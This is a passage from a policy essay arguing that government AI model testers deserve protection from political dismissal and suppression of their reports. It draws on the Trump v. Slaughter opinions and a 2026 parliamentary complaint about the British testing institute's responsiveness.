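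Justice Neil Gorsuch also doubted that officials protected from dismissal are neutral. According to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, he wrote that the idea of technical experts scientifically guiding the nation had come to look "quaint". His concern is reasonable when applied to AI testing, because that protection would make it harder to correct a body whose staff all shared one view of AI risk.

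Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had created many agencies to make decisions using nonpartisan expertise and technical knowledge, ABA Journal reports. On this view, insulating those agencies is a democratic choice because elected legislators made it. Legislators also keep some control, since they can change an agency's powers or abolish it.

The case for protecting testers is stronger than for regulators, because a tester only reports what a model did, while an FTC commissioner can help impose a rule on a company. Elected officials can still decide that the benefits of releasing the model outweigh the danger, and voters can judge that decision if the report is public. An official who suppresses the report escapes some of the accountability that the Court wanted to protect.

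Testing still involves choices that belong partly to elected officials, such as whether to spend a limited budget on testing for hacking, biological weapons or loss of human control, and how much danger should trigger a warning. A sensible division would let officials make these choices openly and let the testers judge the results. An administration could then spend less on a risk it considered speculative, but changing or hiding an inconvenient result would break the rules.

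Testers also have to answer to legislators, and they can fail to do so even when they are not insulated from ministers. In September 2026, Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of a House of Commons committee, complained that the British institute had taken almost two months to respond properly to a meeting request. It then offered a date when members would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told its director that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". Ministers' extensive control over the institute had not made it responsive to Parliament. A law that protected testers from dismissal could also require them to appear before legislators and explain their methods.
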